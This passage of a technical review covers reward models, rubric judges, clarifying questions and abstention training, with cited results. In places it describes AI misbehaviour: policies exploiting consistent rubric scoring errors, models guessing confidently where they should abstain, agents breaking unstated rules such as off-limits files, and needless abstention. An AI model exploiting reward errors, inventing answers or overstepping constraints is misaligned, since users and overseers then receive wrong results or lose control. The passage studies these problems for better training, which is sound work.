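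Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
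| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer was barely better than a reference answer alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from the expert information in the rubric. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours models trained with them. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria such as conciseness did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining rubric rewards with reference-answer rewards outperformed either alone.

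Badly chosen criteria can make a rubric useless or harmful. *PReMISE* (2026) found that the 20 criteria in one automatically generated rubric applied to only 3% of prompts on average. Judges using it still predicted 68.7% of preferences, about the same as with another rubric whose criteria applied 82% of the time. The judges presumably relied mostly on their own idea of quality, so good overall accuracy doesn't show that a rubric works.

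Unnecessary style criteria are another risk. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that rubric-based judgements generally became less accurate when the worse response was longer or had more formatting. The wording of grades can also matter. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), model judges and human raters interpreted top grades such as "Entirely accurate" differently. One judge rarely gave the top grade for factual accuracy, though people often did. On another dataset, several judges gave the top grade for coherence when people had chosen the one below. The study didn't test whether milder wording would help.

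The choice of criterion can also affect what a policy learns from the same comparisons. In a short pilot, *RubricOpt* (2026) added either a reasoning criterion or a clarity criterion to some of the examples during DPO, then tested each policy on reasoning problems without a rubric, allowing four attempts per problem. The policy trained with the reasoning criterion solved 70.8% of the problems at least once, and the policy trained with the clarity criterion solved 68.6%. Ordinary DPO also reached 70.8%, so the reasoning criterion brought no gain over it on this test.

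Errors in applying a rubric matter more during reinforcement learning than in a fixed test. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that training rewards the policy for exploiting a consistent scoring error. Its method checks criteria with a program wherever possible and uses a language model only for the rest.

### Reward models steered by examples

Users may find it easier to choose between responses than to write down their criteria. A developer can include some of a user's earlier comparisons in the reward model's input, and the model must infer the criterion from them. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to do this with up to 16 examples at a time. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the probability that one response beats another, and also gives a measure of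 confidence. A penalty discourages predictions far from even odds when the model has few examples.

As the first section explained, a single label for A pushes the ordinary loss towards an infinite score difference. With the penalty, the best value of μ for a pair with one label is

μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where N is the number of examples in the input and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the researchers' preferred value of λ = 0.1, μ* is 92% for one example and 99.4% for 16.

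On RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and mathematics, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without examples, so the steerable model needed many examples to match it. Its advantage is that, unlike a fixed reward model, it can adapt to different preferences. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on safety and helpfulness examples, it followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. Two fixed reward models they tested gained nothing from the same examples.

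Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that labels alone are not enough to adapt to an unfamiliar person. Their proof concerns a simplified transformer that averages the examples and then applies a fixed linear formula. If a person values a feature with strength θ, and only one response in each comparison has it, the average over many examples approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. Multiplying this average by 2.16 gives the correct value for θ = 1 but gives 2.1 for θ = 4. The formula then predicts that the person with θ = 4 will choose the response with the feature 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

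This is a limit of the simplified transformer rather than of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people contradict a weak preference more often than a strong one, so a better method could recover θ from enough labels. Sun and colleagues solve the problem by adding response times, because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. They tested a small language model on data from 42 people choosing between foods. With 16 examples per prediction, adding response times raised accuracy for people new to the model from 63.1% to 70.5%. For long texts, an annotator's response time may depend more on reading than on the strength of the preference.

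### Context that gives away the label

Someone who writes context after seeing the label can easily include the answer. Pitis and colleagues measured this effect with 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses. GPT-4 wrote a criterion for each comparison, with or without seeing the user's vote.

| Context | Accuracy of the fine-tuned 7B reward model |
|---|---|
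| None | 77.2% |
| Criterion written without the vote | 78.1% |
| Criterion written with the vote | 90.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement depended on using the vote to write the criterion. A criterion written this way can still help build a profile for predicting the same user's other choices. But if a developer uses it to train a reward model or report the model's accuracy, the model may only be inferring the vote from the criterion.

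The safest approach is to write the context before anyone has seen the responses. If that isn't possible, the writer shouldn't know which response won. Pitis and colleagues told GPT-4 that a criterion must never answer part of the prompt and shouldn't refer to superficial features such as the level of detail. A developer can also test a criterion on new responses to the same prompt. "Mentions the 1960s" may identify the winning essay on the history of pizza, but it would be a poor way to judge other essays on the topic.

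### Context that no real user would have

Invented context can settle a comparison by assuming a need that no real user has. For example, specifying that someone needs a list of duplicates in alphabetical order by blood type would make one response clearly better, but training on that comparison would not help the reward model judge real requests. Pitis and colleagues therefore required each criterion to be one that a substantial share of people might plausibly adopt, and used GPT-4 Turbo to reject items that failed.

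Generated contexts can each be plausible but appear in the wrong proportions. If 80% of real users have event logs and the generated data contain equal numbers of logs and mailing lists, the reward model may learn the wrong default for prompts that don't mention the purpose. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o's default responses best suit people from Western cultures, people with higher incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. A model that invents users may have similar biases, so developers should take the proportions from real usage where they can. They should also keep some prompts without added context, since many users won't provide any. Pitis and colleagues included about 13,000 ordinary comparisons in their training data, with a general phrase or "N/A" in place of the context.

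### Reward models that ignore the context

A reversal test keeps the prompt and both responses fixed and changes only the context, so that the other response should win. A reward model that ignores the context prefers the same response both times, so it is right about half the time. By this reasoning, the 7B model's original accuracy of 86.7% on criteria could mean that it ignored the context in up to 27% of cases, and its 74.9% on scenarios could mean up to 50%.

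When the context consists of examples, the tester swaps the winner and loser in each one. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with reward models that received a user's earlier comparisons. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed, although the examples now described a user with the opposite tastes. The models did make some use of the examples, since adding them had raised one model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. The researchers suggest that the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics of earlier questions, and found that simple changes to the prompt didn't help.

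Hong and colleagues' model did much better when they reversed its examples, perhaps because those examples all illustrated one clear contrast, such as safe versus harmful responses. Written criteria can also have a strong effect. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) edited a single rubric criterion for each of 398 pairs, and the average shift towards the response the edit favoured was equivalent to multiplying its odds by nearly 100.

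A reward model that passes one reversal test can still fail with other kinds of context. Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 98.5% on reversal data with ordinary criteria. But when they told it to prefer low-quality responses on the Chatbot Arena data, it agreed with the original votes 52% of the time. If it had simply reversed its usual choices, it would have agreed about 23% of the time. Developers should therefore test each kind of context that the reward model will receive.

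One solution is to train on reversal data. Pitis and colleagues picked one item at random from each pair, so neither response was more likely to win and the model had to use the context to predict the label. Wang and colleagues changed the reward model instead. For each user, their method adjusts some of the model's weights by

ΔW = η · Σ v (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻)ᵀ

where kᵢ⁺ and kᵢ⁻ represent the winning and losing responses in example i, v is a direction derived from the part of the model that produces the score, and η sets the size of the change. Swapping the winners and losers reverses the sign of the whole sum, so opposite preferences push the weights in opposite directions. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best alternatives they tested.

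## Labelling ambiguous requests so that a clarifying question can win

Adding context to the data prepares a policy for users who supply that context. But many users send only the request, and the best response may then be to ask what they mean. A policy trained on comparisons will not learn to ask unless clarifying questions win some of them.

### Why a full answer wins when annotators judge one turn

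Annotators usually read the conversation so far and choose between two versions of the assistant's next turn. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, illustrate ambiguity with the question "Who played Annie?" Different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Suppose one response names Aileen Quinn, who starred in 1982, and the other asks which film the user means. The name correctly answers one reading of the question, while the clarifying question contains no answer, and the annotator can't tell whether a good one would follow. An annotator who had no particular film in mind will probably accept that the question is about the 1982 film.

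Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this way of labelling explains why language models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. This is plausible because the value of a clarifying question depends on how different users would reply and whether the policy could use their replies, and an annotator who judges a single turn sees neither.

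### How double-turn labelling works

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that annotators judge the finished exchange instead:

1. Several annotators receive the same request. Each has their own reading of it and expects a particular answer.
2. The policy writes some clarifying questions and a direct answer.
3. Each annotator replies to each clarifying question according to their own reading.
4. The policy uses each reply to write a final answer, which the annotator sees.
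5. Each annotator judges whether the exchange gave them what they wanted.
6. The developer averages these judgements for each first response and turns the resulting ranking into comparisons. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

For questions with short factual answers, the average is simply the share of annotators who received the answer they expected:

score = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[ ŷᵢ = yᵢ ]

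Here k is the number of annotators, yᵢ is the answer annotator i expects, and ŷᵢ is the final answer they receive. The term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer is based on one interpretation of the request and is the same for everyone, so it can match only the answers expected by annotators who share that interpretation.

Suppose three annotators each have a different Annie film in mind, and the policy's answer is right 90% of the time once the film is specified.

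| Request | First response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Who played Annie?" | "Aileen Quinn" | 0.33 |
| "Who played Annie?" | "Do you mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film?" | 0.9 |
| "Who played Annie?" | "Do you mean a film or the stage musical?" | 0.33 |
| "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" | A direct answer | 0.9 |
| "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" | "Do you mean the title role?" | 0.9 |

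For the ambiguous request, the question about the year beats the direct answer. The question about the stage musical only ties with it, because all three annotators reply "a film" and the policy still has to guess. Ties go to the direct answer, so this question loses. The clear request also produces a tie, so the direct answer wins there too. The procedure thus rewards only questions that change what users receive.

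The label applies to the first turn, and the reward model doesn't need the annotators' later replies. The score already averages over the replies different users would give, as a policy must when deciding whether to ask a question. But the score also depends on how well the policy uses the replies, so a developer should generate the final answers with the policy being trained and repeat the labelling when that policy changes substantially.

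The scores also depend on the choice of annotators. Suppose 90% of the people who ask about Annie mean the 2014 film and 5% mean each of the other two. A direct answer that is always right about the 2014 film would satisfy 90% of them, which ties with the clarifying question. With one annotator per film, the same answer scores only 0.33, far below the clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated one user for each distinct answer, so their method gives rare readings as much weight as common ones. Weighting each reading by how often real users mean it would correct this.

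Finally, the tie rule barely penalizes asking. If a direct answer scores 0.8 and a question scores 0.9, the question wins, although every user has to reply and only one in ten benefits. A developer can subtract a fixed penalty from the question's score. With a penalty of 0.15, the question scores 0.75 and the direct answer wins.

### What double-turn labels achieved in a test

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method on AmbigQA, a dataset of Google searches in which annotators recorded the answers to different readings of each question. The test set had 788 unambiguous questions and 1,172 ambiguous ones, which had an average of 3.7 answers each. The expected answers came from people, but language models simulated the user in every exchange.

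The researchers first fine-tuned three base models to write clarifying questions. They sampled six questions per request, ranked them, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. One version ranked the questions by the double-turn score, and another ranked them with an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers that a system gave with the share of its answers that were right. The last column is for a policy that could ask or answer directly, also trained on double-turn labels.

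| Base model | Always answers directly | Always asks, single-turn reward model | Always asks, double-turn labels | Chooses whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the researchers summarise as 4–5%. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on single turns is poor at recognising useful questions, at least with simulated users.

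Asking clarifying questions also raised Llama 2's F1 on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3. The researchers take this to mean that asking can help a model recover correct answers in general. The gain may instead have come from the simulated users knowing the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without naming the answer. Real users who ask a factual question know what they mean but usually don't know the answer, so the benefit of asking them to clarify may be smaller.

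Choosing when to ask was harder. The researchers report a 3% improvement over existing methods in deciding when a direct answer is enough. But the Llama 2 policy's choices matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time. Asking at random equally often matched 52.1% of the time, and a separate model trained to predict whether asking was necessary matched 59.0%. Some of the policy's mismatch may be sensible, because the double-turn score discourages a policy from asking when it couldn't use the reply.

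The test covered only short factual answers and at most one clarifying question. It used one model to ask the question and another to answer after the reply, and merging the two lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points. No human annotators carried out the procedure, so we don't know how reliable it would be with people or how much effort it would take. The work could be considerable, since three annotators replying to six questions each would produce 18 final answers to read for a single request.

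### Why model judges undervalue clarifying questions

A developer could save money by having a language model label the comparisons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often annotators disagree and tested how a model judge handles disagreement. They gave the judge a standard prompt for comparing chatbot responses and recorded how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

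| Annotators' labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with a significant preference on each side | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when annotators were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often on divided pairs, except those with significant preferences on both sides. A developer who used the judge's labels would lose most of the evidence that people had disagreed.

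When one response in a divided pair complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses in a divided pair refused, it chose refusals that suggested a solution 74% of the time and rejected flat statements of inability to comply 71% of the time. A clarifying question also withholds what the user asked for, so a judge that follows this pattern might rate it lower.

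Zhang and colleagues found signs of this. On underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, the judge scored responses that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average and clarifying questions 6.94. They also examined 50 prompts likely to divide annotators, taken from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with a model judge. Eight were underspecified. One of the tested models had asked for clarification on six of those eight, and the clarifying response lost in five cases.

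With only six cases, a fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided 11% of the time. The difference in average scores is stronger evidence, although the responses in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Both results suggest that training on a model's labels of single turns will teach the policy to avoid questions, and that a benchmark with the same judge will then give the policy a higher score for avoiding them.

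Telling the judge that questions are acceptable may help, but a developer would need to check this on comparisons where people have established that the question is better. A safer approach is to give models narrower tasks, with one playing users who read the request differently and another checking whether each final answer matches that user's reading. The label then depends on the outcome of the exchange and much less on the judge's preference among first responses. The simulated users should know only what real users would know.

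### Models that recognise ambiguity but seldom ask

An inability to recognise ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main reason models fail to ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the models typically included an answer in more than 95% of their responses, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

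The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent ability to recognize ambiguity was a tendency to say "ambiguous". The other test prompted the models for an answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

Newer models ask more often in some settings. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and execute its actions. When goals, context or constraints were unclear or missing, agents asked for clarification in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The rate varied more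 between harnesses than between models, so changing the training data is not the only way to get more questions.

### Training a policy when to ask and what to ask

Recent methods reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do this with GRPO and a simulated user who knows the intended meaning. Their reward for a question is its information gain:

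gain = ln P(y* | conversation with the user's reply) − ln P(y* | conversation without it)

Here y* is the correct answer, and P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to it. If the reply raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 before adding it to the reward.

In one of their examples, a user asked for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, but the accompanying table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure. A vague question usually earns little reward because the user's reply doesn't make a correct answer more likely.

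To teach the policy when to ask a clarifying question, the researchers add 0.3 to the reward if it asks about an ambiguous request. They subtract 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or if it asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly leaves the reward unchanged. They tested the resulting 7-billion-parameter policy on 1,952 questions about financial reports, using F1 to measure how closely the final answer's wording matched the correct answer.

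| Rewards added to the score for the final answer | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Reward for when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The full method gave the best answers, but it also asked a clarifying question on 26% of clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the same is true of the test questions, about 61% of the conversations in which the policy asked something began with a clear request. The policy asked much less often on two other sets of factual questions, in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases. Li and colleagues ran the training only once for each setting, with cooperative simulated users. The method also needs every training request to be labelled as ambiguous or clear.

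Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, describe a way to build such labels for questions about images with little effort. One of their questions asks whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year, which depends on where the photographer was. For each of 266 ambiguous questions, they wrote one version that adds the missing fact and another that adds an irrelevant one. The missing fact makes a direct answer appropriate, while the irrelevant fact leaves the question ambiguous. Training on both versions should make a policy less likely to treat a prompt as complete just because it is longer. A builder of preference data could do the same with comparisons, letting the direct answer win when the missing fact is present and the clarifying question win otherwise.

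The policy also has to learn which questions users can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions before a coding agent started repairing a reported fault. They rewarded questions that users could answer, that sought the information most associated with successful repairs, and that didn't repeat the report or each other. They had removed information from the report before giving it to the model, and they counted a question as answerable if it asked for something they had removed.

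| Questions before the repair | Repairs that passed all tests | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Trained model without the reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| None, but with the original full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The difference between 36.8% and 35.6% is only three repairs across 250 test reports. But the trained model achieved a similar result to GPT-5 with about 40% fewer questions, and it lost nearly all its benefit without the reward for answerability. Asking for a stack trace, the record of where a program failed, is useful because a user can copy it, but asking about a cache's internal state usually isn't.

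### The benefit and cost of questions in long tasks

An agent that misreads a request can waste hours or do damage, so clarifying questions may be more valuable than in a chat. But they also interrupt someone who has delegated the work. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects using 285 task variants, made by removing information from tasks that agents could largely handle when fully described. A simulated user supplied the missing information when an agent asked for it.

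On 100 tasks involving external software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of tasks without the user and 78% with the user. GPT-5.2 improved by a similar amount, from 42% to 74%, but it asked questions in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Opus, and asked more of them each time. On a separate set of code-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11% of runs and its success rate didn't change.

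Agents can adjust how often they ask questions when told how much the user minds interruptions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer questions, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and progress rose by 16.7 points. The agent thus asked 53% fewer questions and lost 35% of the benefit, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much the executive minds being interrupted.

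Their method of sorting tasks could also help a dataset builder decide which response should win. They ran agents several times without the missing information:

- If every run failed, the information was critical, so a question should usually win.
- If every run reached the same successful result, the agents could infer the information, and a question was unnecessary.
- If the results varied, the choice depends on how costly a failure would be.

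The developer needs the full task description to judge success. Failure can also mean that removing a condition created a different valid task. For example, removing the age range from "all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users. Pu and colleagues checked for such cases and excluded them.

Agents are especially bad at asking about rules that nobody has mentioned. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents finished 77.5% of tasks when the description left out constraints such as which files were off limits, but every finished run broke at least one missing rule. The researchers estimated the effect of clarification by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked for it with the average result for the complete description. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. These estimates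 are probably optimistic, because a real reply might restore only part of the missing information. They still suggest that training data should include comparisons where the better response checks for permission before acting. An annotator who sees only the finished work could easily prefer the response that broke a rule.

### Asking, stating an assumption or covering several readings

Besides guessing silently or asking a clarifying question, the policy can state an assumption and proceed, or answer several readings at once. Zhang, Knox and Choi compared clarifying questions only with single answers, and acknowledge that a response with several answers might be better when there are few readings. "Who played Annie?" is such a case, since one sentence can name all three actresses.

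A rough calculation helps to choose between these strategies. Assume that each strategy eventually gives every user an equally good answer, so that only the costs differ. Let c be the cost of replying to a question, p the share of users who have the most common reading, and d the cost of a wrong first attempt to a user who notices the stated assumption and corrects it. Let n be the number of readings and e the cost of reading past each extra answer. The average costs are then

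- c for asking,
- (1 − p) · d for stating the most common assumption,
- (n − 1) · e for covering every reading.

The following values are invented, with c = 0.1 throughout.

| Request | p | d | n | e | Ask | Assume | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who played Annie?" | 0.33 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| "Plan five days in Switzerland", with no budget given | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
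| "Delete the old backups", with no date given | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | – | 0.10 | 1.00 | Not possible |

Covering several readings of a request is best when there are few of them and each answer is short. Stating an assumption is best when one reading is much more common and a mistake is easy to correct. Asking is best when a mistake would be serious or irreversible and the user can answer the question. If nobody can supply the missing fact, the response should state that it is unavailable instead of asking for it.

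A response that silently assumes one reading of an ambiguous request is usually worse than one that states its assumption, because a user who meant something else may not notice the mistake. Annotators who share the assumption won't see this problem, so the labelling instructions should tell them to prefer the response that states it. The instructions should also limit how many readings a response may cover, because a response that lists every conceivable reading could satisfy all the annotators and still be tiresome to read.

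The judge's scores of 8.48 and 6.94 are a poor basis for choosing between covering and asking, since they may reflect the judge's bias against questions more than what users want. A better test would have people complete all three kinds of exchange and measure the time they spend. Their preferences will still depend on how disruptive a question is in their setting. That is part of the task context, so a comparison between asking and assuming may be indeterminate until the prompt indicates whether the user is available to reply.

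## Questions that cannot be answered from the information given

A clarifying question helps only if someone can supply the missing information. Suppose a worksheet asks: "A train left at 3 p.m. and arrived at 5 p.m. How far did it travel?" The meaning is clear, but the distance depends on the speed, and a user who copied the question from the worksheet doesn't know the speed. The best response is to say that the speed is missing.

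*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) separates unanswerable questions from ambiguous ones, where the user's meaning is unclear. Its category of unanswerable questions includes those with missing conditions, false premises or contradictions, and those about things nobody knows. (Known facts that the policy hasn't learned raise the separate problem discussed earlier.) Training that rewards only right answers gives a policy little incentive to abstain on unanswerable questions.

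### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a response receives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy has a probability p of being right, a guess receives p on average and an abstention receives 0. Guessing is therefore better on average whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mainly grade responses this way. Developers who select models by accuracy also reward guessing, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini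 is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions, although it gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

GRPO strongly reinforces a single lucky guess among eight responses and makes the other seven less likely, whether they were wrong answers or abstentions. The proof assumes that a right answer exists, though. If a question is unanswerable and has no reference answer, every response earns 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. The policy can still learn from other training questions to always give an answer.

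### The threshold for abstaining

If a policy receives a reward of r for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then answering earns p on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right. The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering when p > r and abstaining when p < r.

A developer can get the same effect by penalising errors. If an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when p > L/(1 + L). To set the threshold at t, the developer solves t = L/(1 + L) for the penalty:

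L = t / (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula and the 2026 version both give 3. Subtracting t from every reward in the first scoring scheme and dividing by 1 − t gives the second. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference, so both schemes train the policy in the same way.

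The right threshold depends on how much an error would harm the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. The threshold is therefore part of the task context, and they propose stating it in the prompt. They tested four leading models of 2025 on 4,326 factual questions with the rule stated. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so abstaining every time would have scored higher.

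Smaller open models may barely respond to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model follows the stated rule.

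Moon also fine-tuned a model to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, though Moon trained it only once and on more examples. Both versions answered over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 when the prompt also included an instruction to reply in a few words. A developer who writes thresholds into training prompts should therefore vary both the values and the wording.

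### The hallucination tax experiment

Thresholds matter when the policy is unsure of an answer, but a question with a missing condition has no right answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied whether a policy can learn to recognise such questions. They use "tax" to mean a drop in abstention after reinforcement learning on problems that all have answers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before this training and on 8% afterwards.

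To create unanswerable training problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems, in one of five ways.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | A problem about consecutive integers starting with 1 no longer gives the starting number |
| Make key information ambiguous | "The set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" becomes "the set of some positive integers" |
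| Add unrealistic or conflicting conditions | A polynomial has to take values that contradict each other |
| Ask about something absent from the problem | A problem about the angle between a clock's hands asks for "the previous angle" |
| Delete the question | A problem describes some numbers and their average but asks nothing |

The model could choose the method or decline to rewrite a problem, because some changes would be too obvious, such as a clock showing 25:15. Two of the researchers then checked a sample of 300 and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites to be validly unanswerable, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. They discussed their disagreements, but their final reported agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519), which suggests that even people with relevant expertise found some problems hard to classify.

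The remaining 13% matter because they are rewarded as if they were unanswerable. If a developer replaces 100 of 1,000 training problems with rewrites, about 13 of the rewrites will have an answer, and the policy will receive a reward of 1 for abstaining on them and 0 for answering correctly. These 13 are only 1.4% of the answerable problems, but they are probably the ones that look most like unanswerable problems. If the developer replaces half of the data, about one in nine answerable problems will be rewarded incorrectly.

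Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, after replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

The table compares training with no unanswerable problems to training with 10% unanswerable problems. UMWP contains unanswerable maths problems, SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, and GSM8K contains ordinary school maths problems.

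| Model | Abstained on UMWP | Abstained on SelfAware | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

The three larger models learned to abstain on maths problems and also abstained on factual questions, which were not in the training data. The researchers take this as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But their version of SelfAware has no answerable questions, so a model that abstained on everything would score 1.00. The GSM8K results rule out such blanket abstention for school maths, but none of the tests measured needless abstention on factual questions. It's also unclear how much of the drop from 0.90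 to 0.85 came from needless abstention and how much from wrong answers.

When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the smallest model barely learned to abstain on maths problems. At 30%, its average abstention rate across the three unanswerable test sets rose to about 0.9, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems. Some other models lost more accuracy at higher shares. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45, and Llama's from 0.36 to 0.25. Some of this loss may have occurred because the unanswerable problems replaced solvable ones, which left the models fewer to practise on.

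### When this reward favours abstaining

Let s be the probability that a question is unanswerable, given what the policy can recognise in it, and p the probability of answering correctly if it is answerable. Abstaining earns s on average under this reward, and answering earns (1 − s)p. The policy should therefore abstain when

s > (1 − s)p, or equivalently p < s / (1 − s)

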